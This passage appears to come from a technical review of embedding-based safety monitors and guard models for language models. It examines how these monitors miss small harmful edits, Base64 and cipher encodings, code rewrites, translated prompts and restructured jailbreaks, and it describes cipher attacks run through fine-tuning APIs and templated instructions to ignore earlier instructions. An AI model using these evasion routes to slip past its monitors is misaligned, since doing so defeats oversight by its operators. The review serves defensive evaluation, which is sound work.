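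Farhad and Dass also provide some evidence that does not depend on the baseline. For about 1,088 pairs, they compared the changed parts of the two functions' syntax trees, which represent the structure of code. In 20.5% of pairs, the embeddings were closer than the median, but the structure had changed more than the median. That share would be about 25% if the two measures were unrelated, so embedding distance is a poor guide to how much a patch changed.

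Newer encoders are much better at recognizing what code does, but that may not help them notice a small harmful edit. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 encoders released between 2022 and 2025. One test searched for programs that solve the same problem in a different programming language, and a second searched for programs by the same author. The table gives the share of searches with at least one correct program among the ten nearest.

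| Encoder | Same problem | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| BGE-M3 | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| UniXcoder | 12.6% | 88.8% |

The two scores had a correlation of −0.93 across the 14 encoders. Encoders that group programs by purpose give little weight to how the code is written, and a patch usually changes a detail of the code but not its purpose. Encoders that retain such details also retain variable names and formatting, which rarely matter for security.

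Larger models may not help here either. As the Qwen3 encoders grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the search by purpose improved from 94.2% to 99.1%, while the search by author fell from 41.3% to 32.3%. The same encoders got better at rejecting edited sentences as they grew, so results for prose may not carry over to code. The evidence on newer encoders is indirect, because Sun and colleagues did not compare vulnerable functions with patched ones, and their controlled edits all preserved what the program does.

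### Why patch-checking tools look for the changed code first

Companies often copy open-source code into their products, and a security fix may reach some copies late or never. Tools that look for missing fixes face the same problem as a safety monitor, because the vulnerable and patched versions are nearly identical.

*Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchAlign, a tool that checks compiled programs. In one example, a fix to the network tool tcpdump raises two length checks from 8 bytes to 12. The compiler can merge the repaired function into a larger one, which surrounds the two numbers with many unrelated instructions.

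Developers train encoders for compiled code to place different builds of the same source close together, since compilers can produce very different instructions from one program. That makes the encoders good at finding the right function. It also makes them insensitive to a patch, which may change fewer instructions than a different compiler setting does. PatchAlign therefore uses embeddings only for the search:

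1. It splits the functions into overlapping windows that together cover every instruction, and embeds each window.
2. It retrieves the windows most similar to the known function, then ranks the functions they came from by comparing individual instructions and the calls between functions.
3. A language model checks up to ten candidates and rejects unrelated code.
4. A language model compares the chosen code with both the vulnerable and the patched version, following a plan that describes what distinguishes them.

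The windows solve another problem with length. An encoder can take in only a limited number of tokens, and many systems cut off the rest, so an edit beyond the cut-off does not change the embedding. Wang and colleagues found that nearly half of the relevant functions exceeded 1,024 tokens in programs compiled for small size.

*VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) also searches with embeddings and then uses a language model, but it uses embeddings for one of the finer decisions too. It retrieves functions similar to a known vulnerable one and discards any whose embeddings are closer to the fixed version. Claude Sonnet 4 then checks whether the rest still contain the flaw. The researchers used the tool to propose 400 fixes to 284 open-source projects. The projects had accepted 75 of them by June 2025, and 15 of the discoveries led to new entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

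The tool finds real vulnerabilities, but its discarding step may lose some. If the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function have a cosine of 0.9988, then by the carry-over bound a candidate's cosines with the two versions can differ by at most 0.049. A copy of the vulnerable function with different names and formatting could easily be slightly closer to the fixed version, and the tool would then discard it before it reached the language model.

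A language model that reads the code can also misjudge it. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families to detect vulnerable code. Without training on written reasoning, the models scored well when the harmless examples were unrelated functions, but they raised many false alarms on patched functions. Training them to reason step by step reduced the false alarms but made them miss more vulnerabilities. Some remaining errors came from misreading the order in which code runs or inventing what a library function does.

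Dilution does not seem to explain these errors, because the correlation between a model's performance and the size of the difference between the two versions was below 0.1 for all five models. PatchAlign's language model has an easier task, because it is given both versions and has to pick the one the code matches. Most codebooks store only the harmful text, so a monitor using one has no harmless version to compare. A guard that checks rewrites has both versions, so it can use an ordinary text comparison to find the changed words and pass them, with the surrounding sentences, to a model that reads them.

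### Are small edits easier to detect in long texts?

Dilution should make small edits harder to detect as texts get longer, and Michail and colleagues found this in their ALEE test. Koomullil's results seem to show the opposite. Two pilot studies measured the selective-sensitivity gap, which is positive when every change of meaning moves the embedding farther than every harmless rewording.

| | Short questions | Paragraphs |
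|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 209 | 64 |
| Typical length | 10–20 tokens | about 110 tokens |
| Positive gap, text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 100% |
| Positive gap, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.6% | 98.4% |
| Median gap, text-embedding-3-large | −0.070 | 0.390 |
| Median gap, all-mpnet-base-v2 | −0.109 | 0.419 |

Both sets of texts came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions with supporting paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each short question, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 edits that changed the meaning, and three other language models checked them.

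Results on the short questions depended heavily on the kind of edit. With text-embedding-3-large, the gap was positive for 97% of questions when the rewordings changed only spacing, capitals or punctuation and the harmful edits replaced one name with another. That fell to 45% when the rewordings were free paraphrases and the harmful edits changed one attribute, such as a date or a number. Koomullil broke the results down this way after seeing the overall result, so the analysis is exploratory, but it agrees with the weak results on numbers in Deng and colleagues' test.

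For the paragraphs, every combination of rewording and edit gave a positive gap with that encoder. Koomullil used the same generator, judges and encoders as before but does not say how many variants each paragraph had. This matters because extra variants can only shrink the gap.

But fewer variants could not explain the whole difference. The median gap was 0.390, so in at least half the paragraphs even the nearest change of meaning was at a squared distance of 0.390 or more, which is a cosine of at most 0.805. When Koomullil compared changes to a single attribute with free paraphrases, the median gap was 0.465, so the cosine was at most 0.77 in half the paragraphs. In the simple additive picture, replacing one part in 110 leaves a cosine of about 0.99. The edits therefore probably changed much more than one word, perhaps because GPT-5 rewrote the text around the altered fact.

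Michail and colleagues edited only one sentence even when the text was a whole paragraph. Their program tries the sentences in order and stops at the first successful edit. An entailment model has to confirm that the edit changed the meaning of the whole paragraph, so ineffective edits are unlikely to explain the lower accuracy on paragraphs.

A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a harmless rewording moves each of n token vectors by 0.5 in its own random direction. These shifts mostly cancel, so the average moves by about 0.5/√n. A harmful edit moves the vectors it affects by 1, all in the same direction.

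| Change | Shift with 10 tokens | Shift with 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Edit to one token | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| Edit to one token in ten | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the short text, the rewording moves the embedding farther than either edit, which matches the negative gaps for most short questions. In the long text, editing one token in ten moves the embedding more than four times as far as the rewording, so the gap is positive, as in the paragraphs that Koomullil tested. Editing a single token in the long text moves the embedding only about a tenth as far as the rewording, which matches the lower accuracy on paragraphs in ALEE. Real rewordings do not move tokens independently, so these distances are only illustrative.

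Patches, changed doses and raised limits are mostly fixed-size edits, so ALEE is the better guide to whether a monitor will detect them in long documents. Koomullil's result applies more when a harmful rewrite changes a constant share of the text. Even then, searches can be unstable despite a positive gap. Rewording a paragraph changed its ten nearest search results in 63% of cases with text-embedding-3-large and in 73% with all-mpnet-base-v2. An operator who needs to catch small edits should test the monitor with one-word changes in documents of the length it will check, and compare the scores with those of harmless rewordings of the same documents.

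## Can it read encoded text?

Encoding changes most of a text's characters but keeps its meaning for anyone who can decode it, unlike a small harmful edit, which changes the meaning but few of the characters. An embedding monitor can compare the encoded text's meaning with its codebook only if its encoder learned the encoding in training or another program decodes the text first.

Encodings fall into three broad classes. Surface encodings swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets or insert invisible characters. Reorderings keep the words or letters but change their order. Ciphers and byte encodings replace every character. Email attachments and configuration files often contain Base64, a standard byte encoding that writes any file as plain letters and digits, so much encoded text is harmless.

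### What is left for the encoder

An encoder places "poison" and "venom" close together because they appear in similar contexts in its training data. In Base64, both words become strings that training texts seldom contain, so the encoder learns little that links them to each other or to the plain words. The tokenizer also cuts these strings into arbitrary fragments. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the same word can produce different letters depending on where in the text it starts.

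The embedding can still reflect surface features, such as the text's length, mix of characters and unusual appearance. These are enough to detect some encodings. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), a score based only on perplexity detected Base64 attacks on one model with an AUC of 0.92. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and a harmless Base64 file would probably have equally high perplexity.

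Surface encodings preserve more usable information, at least for large models. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that look-alike characters in English text lowered language models' accuracy by an average of only 0.11. Smaller classifiers can be more fragile. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that such characters sharply reduced a RoBERTa classifier's detection rate for machine-written text. The paper suggests that these characters turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, which the classifier's training did not cover.

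Ordinary software can undo most surface encodings before the tokenizer runs. The program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses a table to replace look-alike characters with standard letters and deletes invisible characters, which takes almost no time. This worked well on the texts to be checked, but cleaning the training data as well removed useful examples of altered text. Deleting every invisible character can also damage text in some languages, such as Farsi, which uses some of these characters to control how letters join.

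### What a decoding step adds

Ahmed and colleagues tested Base64 decoding in Reflex-Guard, their monitor that classifies embeddings. Before the encoder runs, a program looks for Base64 in the prompt, decodes it and adds the label "DECODED". The encoder is BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters. The team trained the monitor's seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's Red Team collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

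Ahmed and colleagues tested encoded prompts on their most accurate classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with the decoding step and 7 without it. The average harm probability was 0.63 with decoding and 0.09 without.

The classifier's published recall and precision imply that it flagged about 6% of ordinary harmless prompts at the same threshold, so catching 7% is about what one would expect if the embeddings contained nothing about the content.

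The test behind the 100% figure included no harmless text in Base64, so a classifier that flagged everything labeled "DECODED" would have done just as well. The published rule for finding Base64 also accepts any four letters or digits in a row, which would match most English sentences. The actual software is presumably stricter, but an operator should check how often it tries to decode ordinary text.

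### Reflex-Guard's other results

The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. The main test does not rule this out, because its harmful prompts came from three new collections but its 2,000 harmless ones came from AlpacaEval, as in training. A classifier that flagged anything unlike AlpacaEval would score well. Testing it on harmless prompts from a new source, such as real customer questions, would show whether the false-positive rate stays near 6%.

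Ahmed and colleagues also tested 60 restructured prompts, which put a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame. The classifier caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03. But the researchers chose 0.03 by trying thresholds on these same 60 prompts, and other restructured prompts could easily score below it.

The published scores also contradict each other:

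- Most of the 60 prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. A threshold of 0.03 should have missed them.
- The average score was 0.05, and no prompt reached 0.07. If more than half scored 0.023 or less, the average could not be above 0.047.
- The highest score for any harmless test prompt was 0.027. Yet the published precision implies that about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored at least 0.25.

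Readers can't tell which figures are wrong without the individual scores, so an operator should not rely on the 0.03 threshold or the claim that it caused no false alarms. The Base64 comparison is more reliable because both tests used the default threshold and differed only in whether the preprocessing ran.

### Decoding for guard models

Guard models, which are much larger than BGE-small, also benefit from decoding. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put decoders for Base64 and a simple letter-shift cipher in front of Llama Guard 3, along with a translator for one language. They also fine-tuned the guard on examples of the ten kinds of jailbreak in their test. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each version caught.

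| Version | Base64 | Letter-shift cipher | All ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 2.6% | 4.8% | 57.7% |
| With decoding | not reported | not reported | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 92.3% |
| With both | 98.7% | 84.9% | 94.1% |

Decoding was apparently not the only reason for the improvement on encoded prompts. Prompts in Base64 or the letter-shift cipher made up a fifth of the test, so a guard that missed all of them could have caught at most 80% overall. The fine-tuned guard caught 92.3% without a decoder, so it must have flagged at least about 60% of these encoded prompts.

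The guard probably flagged the encoded prompts without decoding them. Its fine-tuning data was 940 jailbreak prompts, all labeled "unsafe", so it could have learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm. The test would not have exposed this, because its harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions, apparently all in plain text. A guard that blocks all encoded text may suit a customer service chatbot but would be a nuisance for programmers who work with Base64.

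The decoders added about 38 milliseconds to the guard's 333. Decoding the letter-shift cipher took nearly all of that added time, because the program tries every possible shift and picks the result most like English. Each decoder handles only the code it was written for.

A language model can serve as a more general decoder. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the protected model extract any text from images and restate encoded requests in plain language. A guard then checked the restatement. The researchers tested five guards with each of two models, using eleven encodings.

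Restating a request can lose information that an exact decoder would keep. When the request was inside an image, a direct transcript kept about 80% of its content words, while the restatement kept about 40%. For requests written as program code, Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the originals but only 21% of the restatements.

The remedy in *Blind, Not Weak* is to check the text both before and after decoding and block the request if either check flags it. An embedding monitor could do the same by taking the higher of the two scores. Like a larger codebook, a second check produces more false alarms. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can be as high as 2%.

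The first version, which checked only the restatement, raised the refusal rate for harmless requests in nine of the ten pairings of guard and model. Adding the check on the earlier text raised the rate further in all ten, by 1 to 26 percentage points. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that look dangerous, so the increase would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic.

### Was the content unread or ignored?

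When a guard model misses an encoded attack, it may never have represented the harmful content, or it may have represented the content but still returned "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Unread or Unenforced?*.

The two failures need different remedies. If the guard can't read the encoded text, more training on safe and unsafe verdicts won't help, because its activations contain nothing about the content to base a verdict on. The operator needs a decoder or a model that knows the code. If the activations do represent the content but the guard still passes it, better training on verdicts could fix the problem.

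Zhang and colleagues examined the activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to tell the failures apart. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. For each guard, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless plain text, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. If the probe still separates the two, the guard has probably recovered some of the content.

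They tried the probe at 32 layers and two text positions, and kept the best of the 64 results for each encoding. The best of that many results can look good by chance, so they compared it with the best results after shuffling the labels. They then added stricter checks. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed at each stage.

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
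| Beats labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beats results on encodings the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Also works on prompts outside the probe's training data | 3 | 4 |

The length check ruled out more encodings than any other check. Harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, so length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.65. Every encoding preserved enough of this difference for a probe to use. The check shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, which gives the shuffled versions the same advantage.

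Zhang and colleagues next asked the general language models underlying the guards to write out the decoded text. Llama's base model never succeeded on 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's never did on 14. If the guards have the same limits, the probe's results on those encodings reflect only surface traces. An encoding counted as measurable only if it scored clearly higher than that baseline.

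This check removed the most striking result. On one letter-shift cipher, the probe indicated that Llama Guard 3 had represented 77 of the 100 harmful prompts, yet the model blocked none. Its base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe had almost certainly detected something other than the prompts' content.

The encoded prompts were versions of the prompts the probe had trained on, so it could score well by recognising individual prompts. For the last check in the table, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and one more encoding dropped out for Llama Guard 3.

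A separate check ruled out one encoding for WildGuard. Each encoded prompt followed a sentence naming the encoding, and that sentence alone might have triggered the block. With the sentence added, WildGuard blocked 44 of the 100 harmless plain-text prompts but only 25 of the 100 encoded harmful ones. Its block rate on that encoding is therefore not evidence that it responded to the prompts' content.

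The three encodings that remained for each guard were look-alike characters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat reversed word order as a control because it leaves every word intact. The number of harmful prompts that a guard represented but passed was clearly above zero only for invisible characters. It was 8 per 100 for Llama Guard 3 and 7 per 100 for WildGuard, down from 17 and 23 before the memory check.

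A prompt counts as represented if the probe scores it higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless prompts would count too. WildGuard let through 29 of the 100 harmful prompts, and a quarter of 29 is about 7, the same as the reported figure. Llama Guard 3 let through 17, which would give about 4 by chance, half the reported 8. The evidence that the guard represented harmful content but ignored it is reasonable for Llama Guard 3 and weak for WildGuard. It doesn't show that either guard could have used the content, which would require changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

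Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any of the 12 ciphers and byte encodings. Zhang and colleagues class the guards' ability to decode these prompts as unmeasured. Their linear probe takes one token's activations at a time, and content could be spread over several tokens or stored in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

An operator could run the same test on a sentence encoder by training a classifier on embeddings of plain text and applying it to embeddings of encoded text. The checks for length and memory would matter just as much. BGE-small has less than 1% as many parameters as either base model, so it is unlikely to decode ciphers that they cannot.

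### Using a model that has learned the cipher

A probe does not have to decode text if the model it monitors has already learned the code. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this for fine-tuning services, which let customers train their own copy of a provider's model. A customer can misuse such a service by teaching the copy a cipher, then using that cipher to exchange harmful questions and answers with it.

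Youstra and colleagues' benchmark, CIFR, includes copies of Llama 3.1 70B that had each learned one of seven ciphers, and others fine-tuned for ordinary purposes such as answering questions about proteins. They trained a single probe on activations from many copies, covering four of the ciphers, and compared it with three other monitors. The probe is a linear classifier that takes the activations for a prompt's last token at one middle layer.

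| Monitor | Accuracy across the seven ciphers |
|---|---|
| Probe on the copy's activations | 96.8–100% |
| The copy itself, with a prompt to check for harm | 87.4–99.9% |
| A separate Claude model, with a warning about ciphers | 45.8–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0–0.2% |

The probe averaged over 99%. On the three ciphers missing from its training it scored 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5%, and the last belonged to a new family. The Claude model caught everything in the five ciphers that look like code, but only 46% and 81% in the two that hide a message in ordinary-looking verse. It was probably reacting mostly to the text's unusual appearance, especially as it was instructed to answer "unsafe" whenever in doubt. The copy did fairly well at checking its own input, but a customer who controls its training could teach it to approve harmful requests.

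Like the tests of Reflex-Guard and DecipherGuard, CIFR contains no harmless text in cipher, so a probe that flagged every ciphered prompt would get a perfect score on all seven ciphers. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training greatly improved its results on others. They interpret this as evidence that different ciphers share a representation of harm, but the probe could instead have learned to recognise ciphered text in general. This would be easy to test, because the harmless examples used to teach the copies each cipher could serve as the missing test prompts.

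### Why the model's own activations help

A probe of this kind is still likely to do better than an outside monitor, because a model has to compute something about a ciphered question's meaning to answer it correctly, and that computation takes place in its activations. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found evidence that language models can decode ciphered input internally, although the effect on their accuracy was small. An outside encoder has only the text to work from, and its training data may not include any examples of the code.

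More capable models could widen this gap. Youstra and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned poorly in cipher, and that larger models kept more of their plain-text ability when using it. As models improve, they would therefore be able to use more codes that a monitor's small, fixed encoder can't read.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit on outside monitors. For some language models, certain harmful prompts can't be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, which the model has time for but the filter does not. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and uses artificial models, so it does not show how often real filters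 fail.

Using the model's activations solves the speed problem, because the model has already processed the text. But the probe needs the activations of every fine-tuned copy while that copy is running, and normally only the provider has access to them. The provider must also collect labelled examples from many copies to train the probe, and would probably have to repeat this for each new base model.

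A customer who can reach a closed model only through its public interface has fewer options. They can decode common formats, check both the original and decoded versions of each prompt, and check the model's answers. Checking answers helps when the model replies in plain text, but in the attacks that CIFR covers, the answers are also in cipher.

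## Does it treat prose, code and other languages alike?

Translating a request into Arabic or rewriting it as a Python function replaces most of its characters, as a cipher does. But encoders' training data usually contains plenty of Arabic and Python, so an encoder could learn to place the new version near the original.

A monitor that treats prose, code and other languages differently can make two kinds of error. A codebook monitor misses a harmful request whose new form lies far from the stored prompts. A drift monitor raises a false alarm when harmless text, such as an answer in Russian, lies far from its English references. Even a new framing in plain English can cause a miss. Reflex-Guard, for example, let through 60 restructured prompts at its default threshold.

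Nobody seems to have tested an embedding-distance safety monitor on the same harmful content in prose and in code. The evidence on code comes from code search and tools that look for copied programs, which also compare embeddings. Alanova and colleagues tested a monitor directly on human languages.

### How encoders learn to match descriptions with code

A code search engine has to match a description, such as "find the lowest set bit", to a function, so developers train code-search encoders on pairs of descriptions and functions. Some descriptions come from docstrings, the short explanations that programmers write inside functions. Docstrings make up 62% of the queries in *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026), a benchmark with 119,720 pairs. Some developers also add code that does not match the description. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which covers a Russian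 business platform, provides 784,057 artificial training examples, each with a query, a matching piece of code and a non-matching one.

This kind of training teaches an encoder to score the right function above other functions, but it doesn't necessarily bring code and prose close together. If every function's embedding includes the same component g, which marks it as code, then g adds the same amount, q·g, to every function's score for a query q, and the contrastive loss doesn't change.

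An embedding with four numbers is enough to illustrate the effect on a monitor. The first two numbers give the topic (A or B), the third marks prose and the fourth marks code.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with prose about A |
|---|---|---|
| Prose about A | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 |
| Code about A | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| Code about B | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.00 |
| Prose about B | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.64 |

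A search through the code finds the right function, because its score of 0.36 is higher than 0. But suppose topic A is harmful, topic B is harmless, and the codebook stores only the prose about A. The harmless prose about B scores 0.64 and the harmful code scores 0.36, so any threshold low enough to flag the harmful code also flags the harmless prose.

Real encoders do have a gap between prose and code, according to *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025). Its search system worked better when it compared queries with written descriptions of functions than with the code itself. *PseudoBridge* (2025) tries to narrow the gap by training on pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program's steps that lies between the two.

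### Matching the topic but not the behaviour

Good encoders can still match prose to code very well when every candidate is code. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested 23 encoders on 939 descriptions of Python functions. For each description, the collection contained one correct function and up to four copies of it, each with a single faulty edit. The researchers ran every function to confirm that the correct ones passed their tests and the faulty ones failed at least one.

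The best encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, always placed the correct function among the top ten results. How often it ranked that function first depended on the number of faulty copies in the collection.

| Faulty copies per function | Correct function ranked first | Guessing among the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 33% |
| 3 | 40.2% | 25% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 20% |

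The last column shows the score an encoder would get if it always found the right group of functions but chose among them at random. With four copies, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 21.4%, barely above that baseline. Larger edits were no easier to detect, nor were copies with several faults.

If the encoder is good at code, a codebook that describes a harmful program in prose might therefore detect the program's topic. But it would probably give nearly the same score to a harmless program that differs by one line. The test does not show whether harmless prose would score even higher, because the collection contained no prose.

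### Why general encoders group code by form

Sun and colleagues found that BGE-M3, the main encoder in the codebook study, is much worse at matching programs by purpose across programming languages than at matching them by author. This is probably because ordinary training pairs rarely link a Python program to a Java program for the same task, while code from one project or web page tends to share its language, names and layout. Encoders made for code can have a similar weakness. *UniCoR* (2025) found poor results across programming languages for all the models it tested.

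This grouping can also cause false alarms. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, tested BGE-M3 on pairs of programs and classed a pair as doing the same thing if its cosine similarity was above 0.6. All the pairs that did the same thing were classed correctly. But the published scores imply that this was true of only about 2% of pairs that differed in both form and function, and about 0.1% of pairs that looked alike but did different things. If an operator added a harmful program to a codebook and kept a threshold near 0.6, many harmless programs would probably trigger an alarm.

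Training on such pairs substantially raised the implied rejection rates, to about 73% and 59%, and the encoder still accepted every pair of programs that did the same thing. However, the researchers generated the training and test programs in the same way, so the improvement may be smaller on other code.

In code, names are an important part of form. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in C and C++ functions with neutral ones such as "func_a", and search results became much worse. Compiling the functions into low-level code, which also removes names, had a similar effect. The search queries described what each function was for without using its names, so the encoders were not just matching identical words. They seem to have inferred a function's purpose partly from what its names mean. Fine-tuning improved some encoders overall but did not close the gap.

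A function without helpful names ranks especially low in search results when other functions still have theirs. In *SACL* (2025), the encoder GIST-large ranked the correct function 87th on average when all the code had lost its names and docstrings, but 288th when only the correct function had lost them, because irrelevant but well-documented code scored higher.

### Does renaming matter more than changing behaviour?

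Sun and colleagues measured how far an embedding moves when code changes but its behaviour does not. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 300 short functions in different ways and kept only versions that passed 100 tests. The table shows the average cosine distance between original and rewritten functions when more than two thirds of the code had changed.

| What changed | Voyage-code-3 | BGE-M3 | UniXcoder |
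|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and branches | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.167 |
| Names, layout and comments | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.288 |
| Added code that does nothing | 0.089 | 0.195 | 0.453 |

With all three encoders, changing a program's names and layout moved its embedding more than rewriting its loops and branches did. Adding code that doesn't affect the result moved it furthest.

None of these rewrites changed what the program did, so the table does not directly compare renaming with a change in behaviour. Security patches do change behaviour, and Farhad and Dass, using CodeBERT, found an average distance of only about 0.001 between vulnerable and patched functions. But Sun and colleagues did not test CodeBERT, and distances from different encoders are not on the same scale.

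*CreativeBench* (2026) reports a much smaller effect of renaming. With CodeXEmbed, an encoder built for code, renaming one variable moved the embedding by 0.0008 and adding a short comment moved it by 0.0075, compared with an average distance of 0.081 between different models' solutions to the same task. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024), renaming a variable was also the easiest harmless change for similarity measures to recognise. The hardest harmful changes produced programs that were close in embedding space but behaved in opposite ways.

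Much of the disagreement probably comes from how many names were changed, because renaming everything alters far more of the text than renaming one variable. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a direct comparison, a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs called LoCaL. It includes pairs that look alike but behave differently, and pairs that look different but behave alike. All four similarity measures tested did much worse on these pairs, and one based on CodeBERT's embeddings largely followed surface similarity.

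In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), word-level rewrites of programs lowered detection of matching programs in all 29 evaluations, including those of detectors that explicitly represent program structure with syntax trees or graphs.

### Describing code before embedding it

If embeddings mostly reflect form, one remedy is to convert all inputs to the same form before embedding them. In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise each program in prose, then embedded the summary. They measured how well the embeddings separated related pairs of programs from unrelated ones, and reported the AUC of the best encoder for each dataset.

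| Related pairs | Raw code | Prose summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, one programming language | 0.913 | 0.855 |
| Same function, different programming languages | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| Same type of security flaw, mostly Python | 0.624 | 0.761 |
| Same type of security flaw, several languages | 0.573 | 0.708 |

Summaries helped most when the form varied. Within one programming language, raw code worked better than summaries, perhaps because shared wording and structure are useful clues there that summaries discard.

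The researchers also copied real security flaws into other programs and tried to match each copy to its source. Word-frequency vectors had an AUC of 0.628 on the code and 0.939 on the summaries. These vectors don't use a neural encoder, so the improvement comes from the summaries themselves.

An operator could summarise code in the same way before comparing it with a prose codebook, although these results don't show how well that would work for harmful requests. The language model would have to process every program, losing much of the speed that makes embedding monitors attractive. An AUC of 0.708 is also too low for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

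### An English codebook tested in four languages

Alanova and colleagues tested whether a codebook of English attacks would work in other languages without retraining. They started with 15,237 harmful prompts from a public collection and removed duplicates, very short prompts and damaged text. They then kept only the prompts that at least one of two guard models also judged unsafe, which left 13,811 in the codebook.

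The test prompts came from four benchmarks, described in the table below. Google Translate and M2M100, an open translation model, each translated them from English into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The monitor then compared the translations directly with the English codebook, using BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large or jina-embeddings-v3. The ranges in the BGE-M3 results below cover the three languages and both translators.

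| Benchmark | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall at 1% false positives, English | Recall at 1% false positives, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the codebook | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Templated attacks | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (the most varied) | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

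Templated attacks reuse familiar wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Their translations stay close enough to the English entries that the monitor catches most of these attacks.

Translation probably did even less damage there than the summary AUC figures suggest. In a comparison of encoders, the study reports 0.977 to 0.991 for the same translated attacks, and its detailed results support these higher figures. For Google's Chinese translations, one threshold caught 94.7% of attacks with 3.6% false positives. Recall cannot fall as the false-positive rate rises, so the AUC must be at least 0.913 (0.947 × 0.964), which is above the summary figure of 0.884. The study also reports two English figures for JailbreakBench, 0.618 and 0.719, so the apparent improvement after translation may not be real.

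### Why translation was not the main obstacle

On Aegis 2.0, the monitor missed almost 97% of the harmful English prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall was slightly higher in every translation, so even perfect translation into English would not have fixed the low recall. The other two encoders did little better, with recall between 1.7% and 7.3% across languages.

The contents of the codebook are a more likely cause. A collection of prompt injections and jailbreaks may have few entries close to the many kinds of harmful request in Aegis 2.0. Some harmless prompts may be just as close to those entries, because they discuss the same topics. JailbreakBench supports this explanation only weakly, because it has just 100 harmless prompts. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one, and a single unusual prompt can change the result.

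Translation mattered more with some encoders. On the benchmark from the codebook's own collection, the AUC for M2M100's Chinese translations was 0.781 with BGE-M3 and 0.733 with multilingual-e5-large. The gap was larger in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which was 21.6% with BGE-M3 and 4.8% with multilingual-e5-large.

Translation also lowered the similarity scores of harmless prompts. On that benchmark, keeping false positives near 1% took a threshold of 0.79 in English and between 0.73 and 0.75 in translation. A single threshold therefore treats languages unequally. With the full codebook, the study's results at what appears to be the common threshold of 0.66 were:

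- in English, 98.1% recall and 80.1% false positives
- in Arabic translated by M2M100, 69.9% recall and 29.0% false positives

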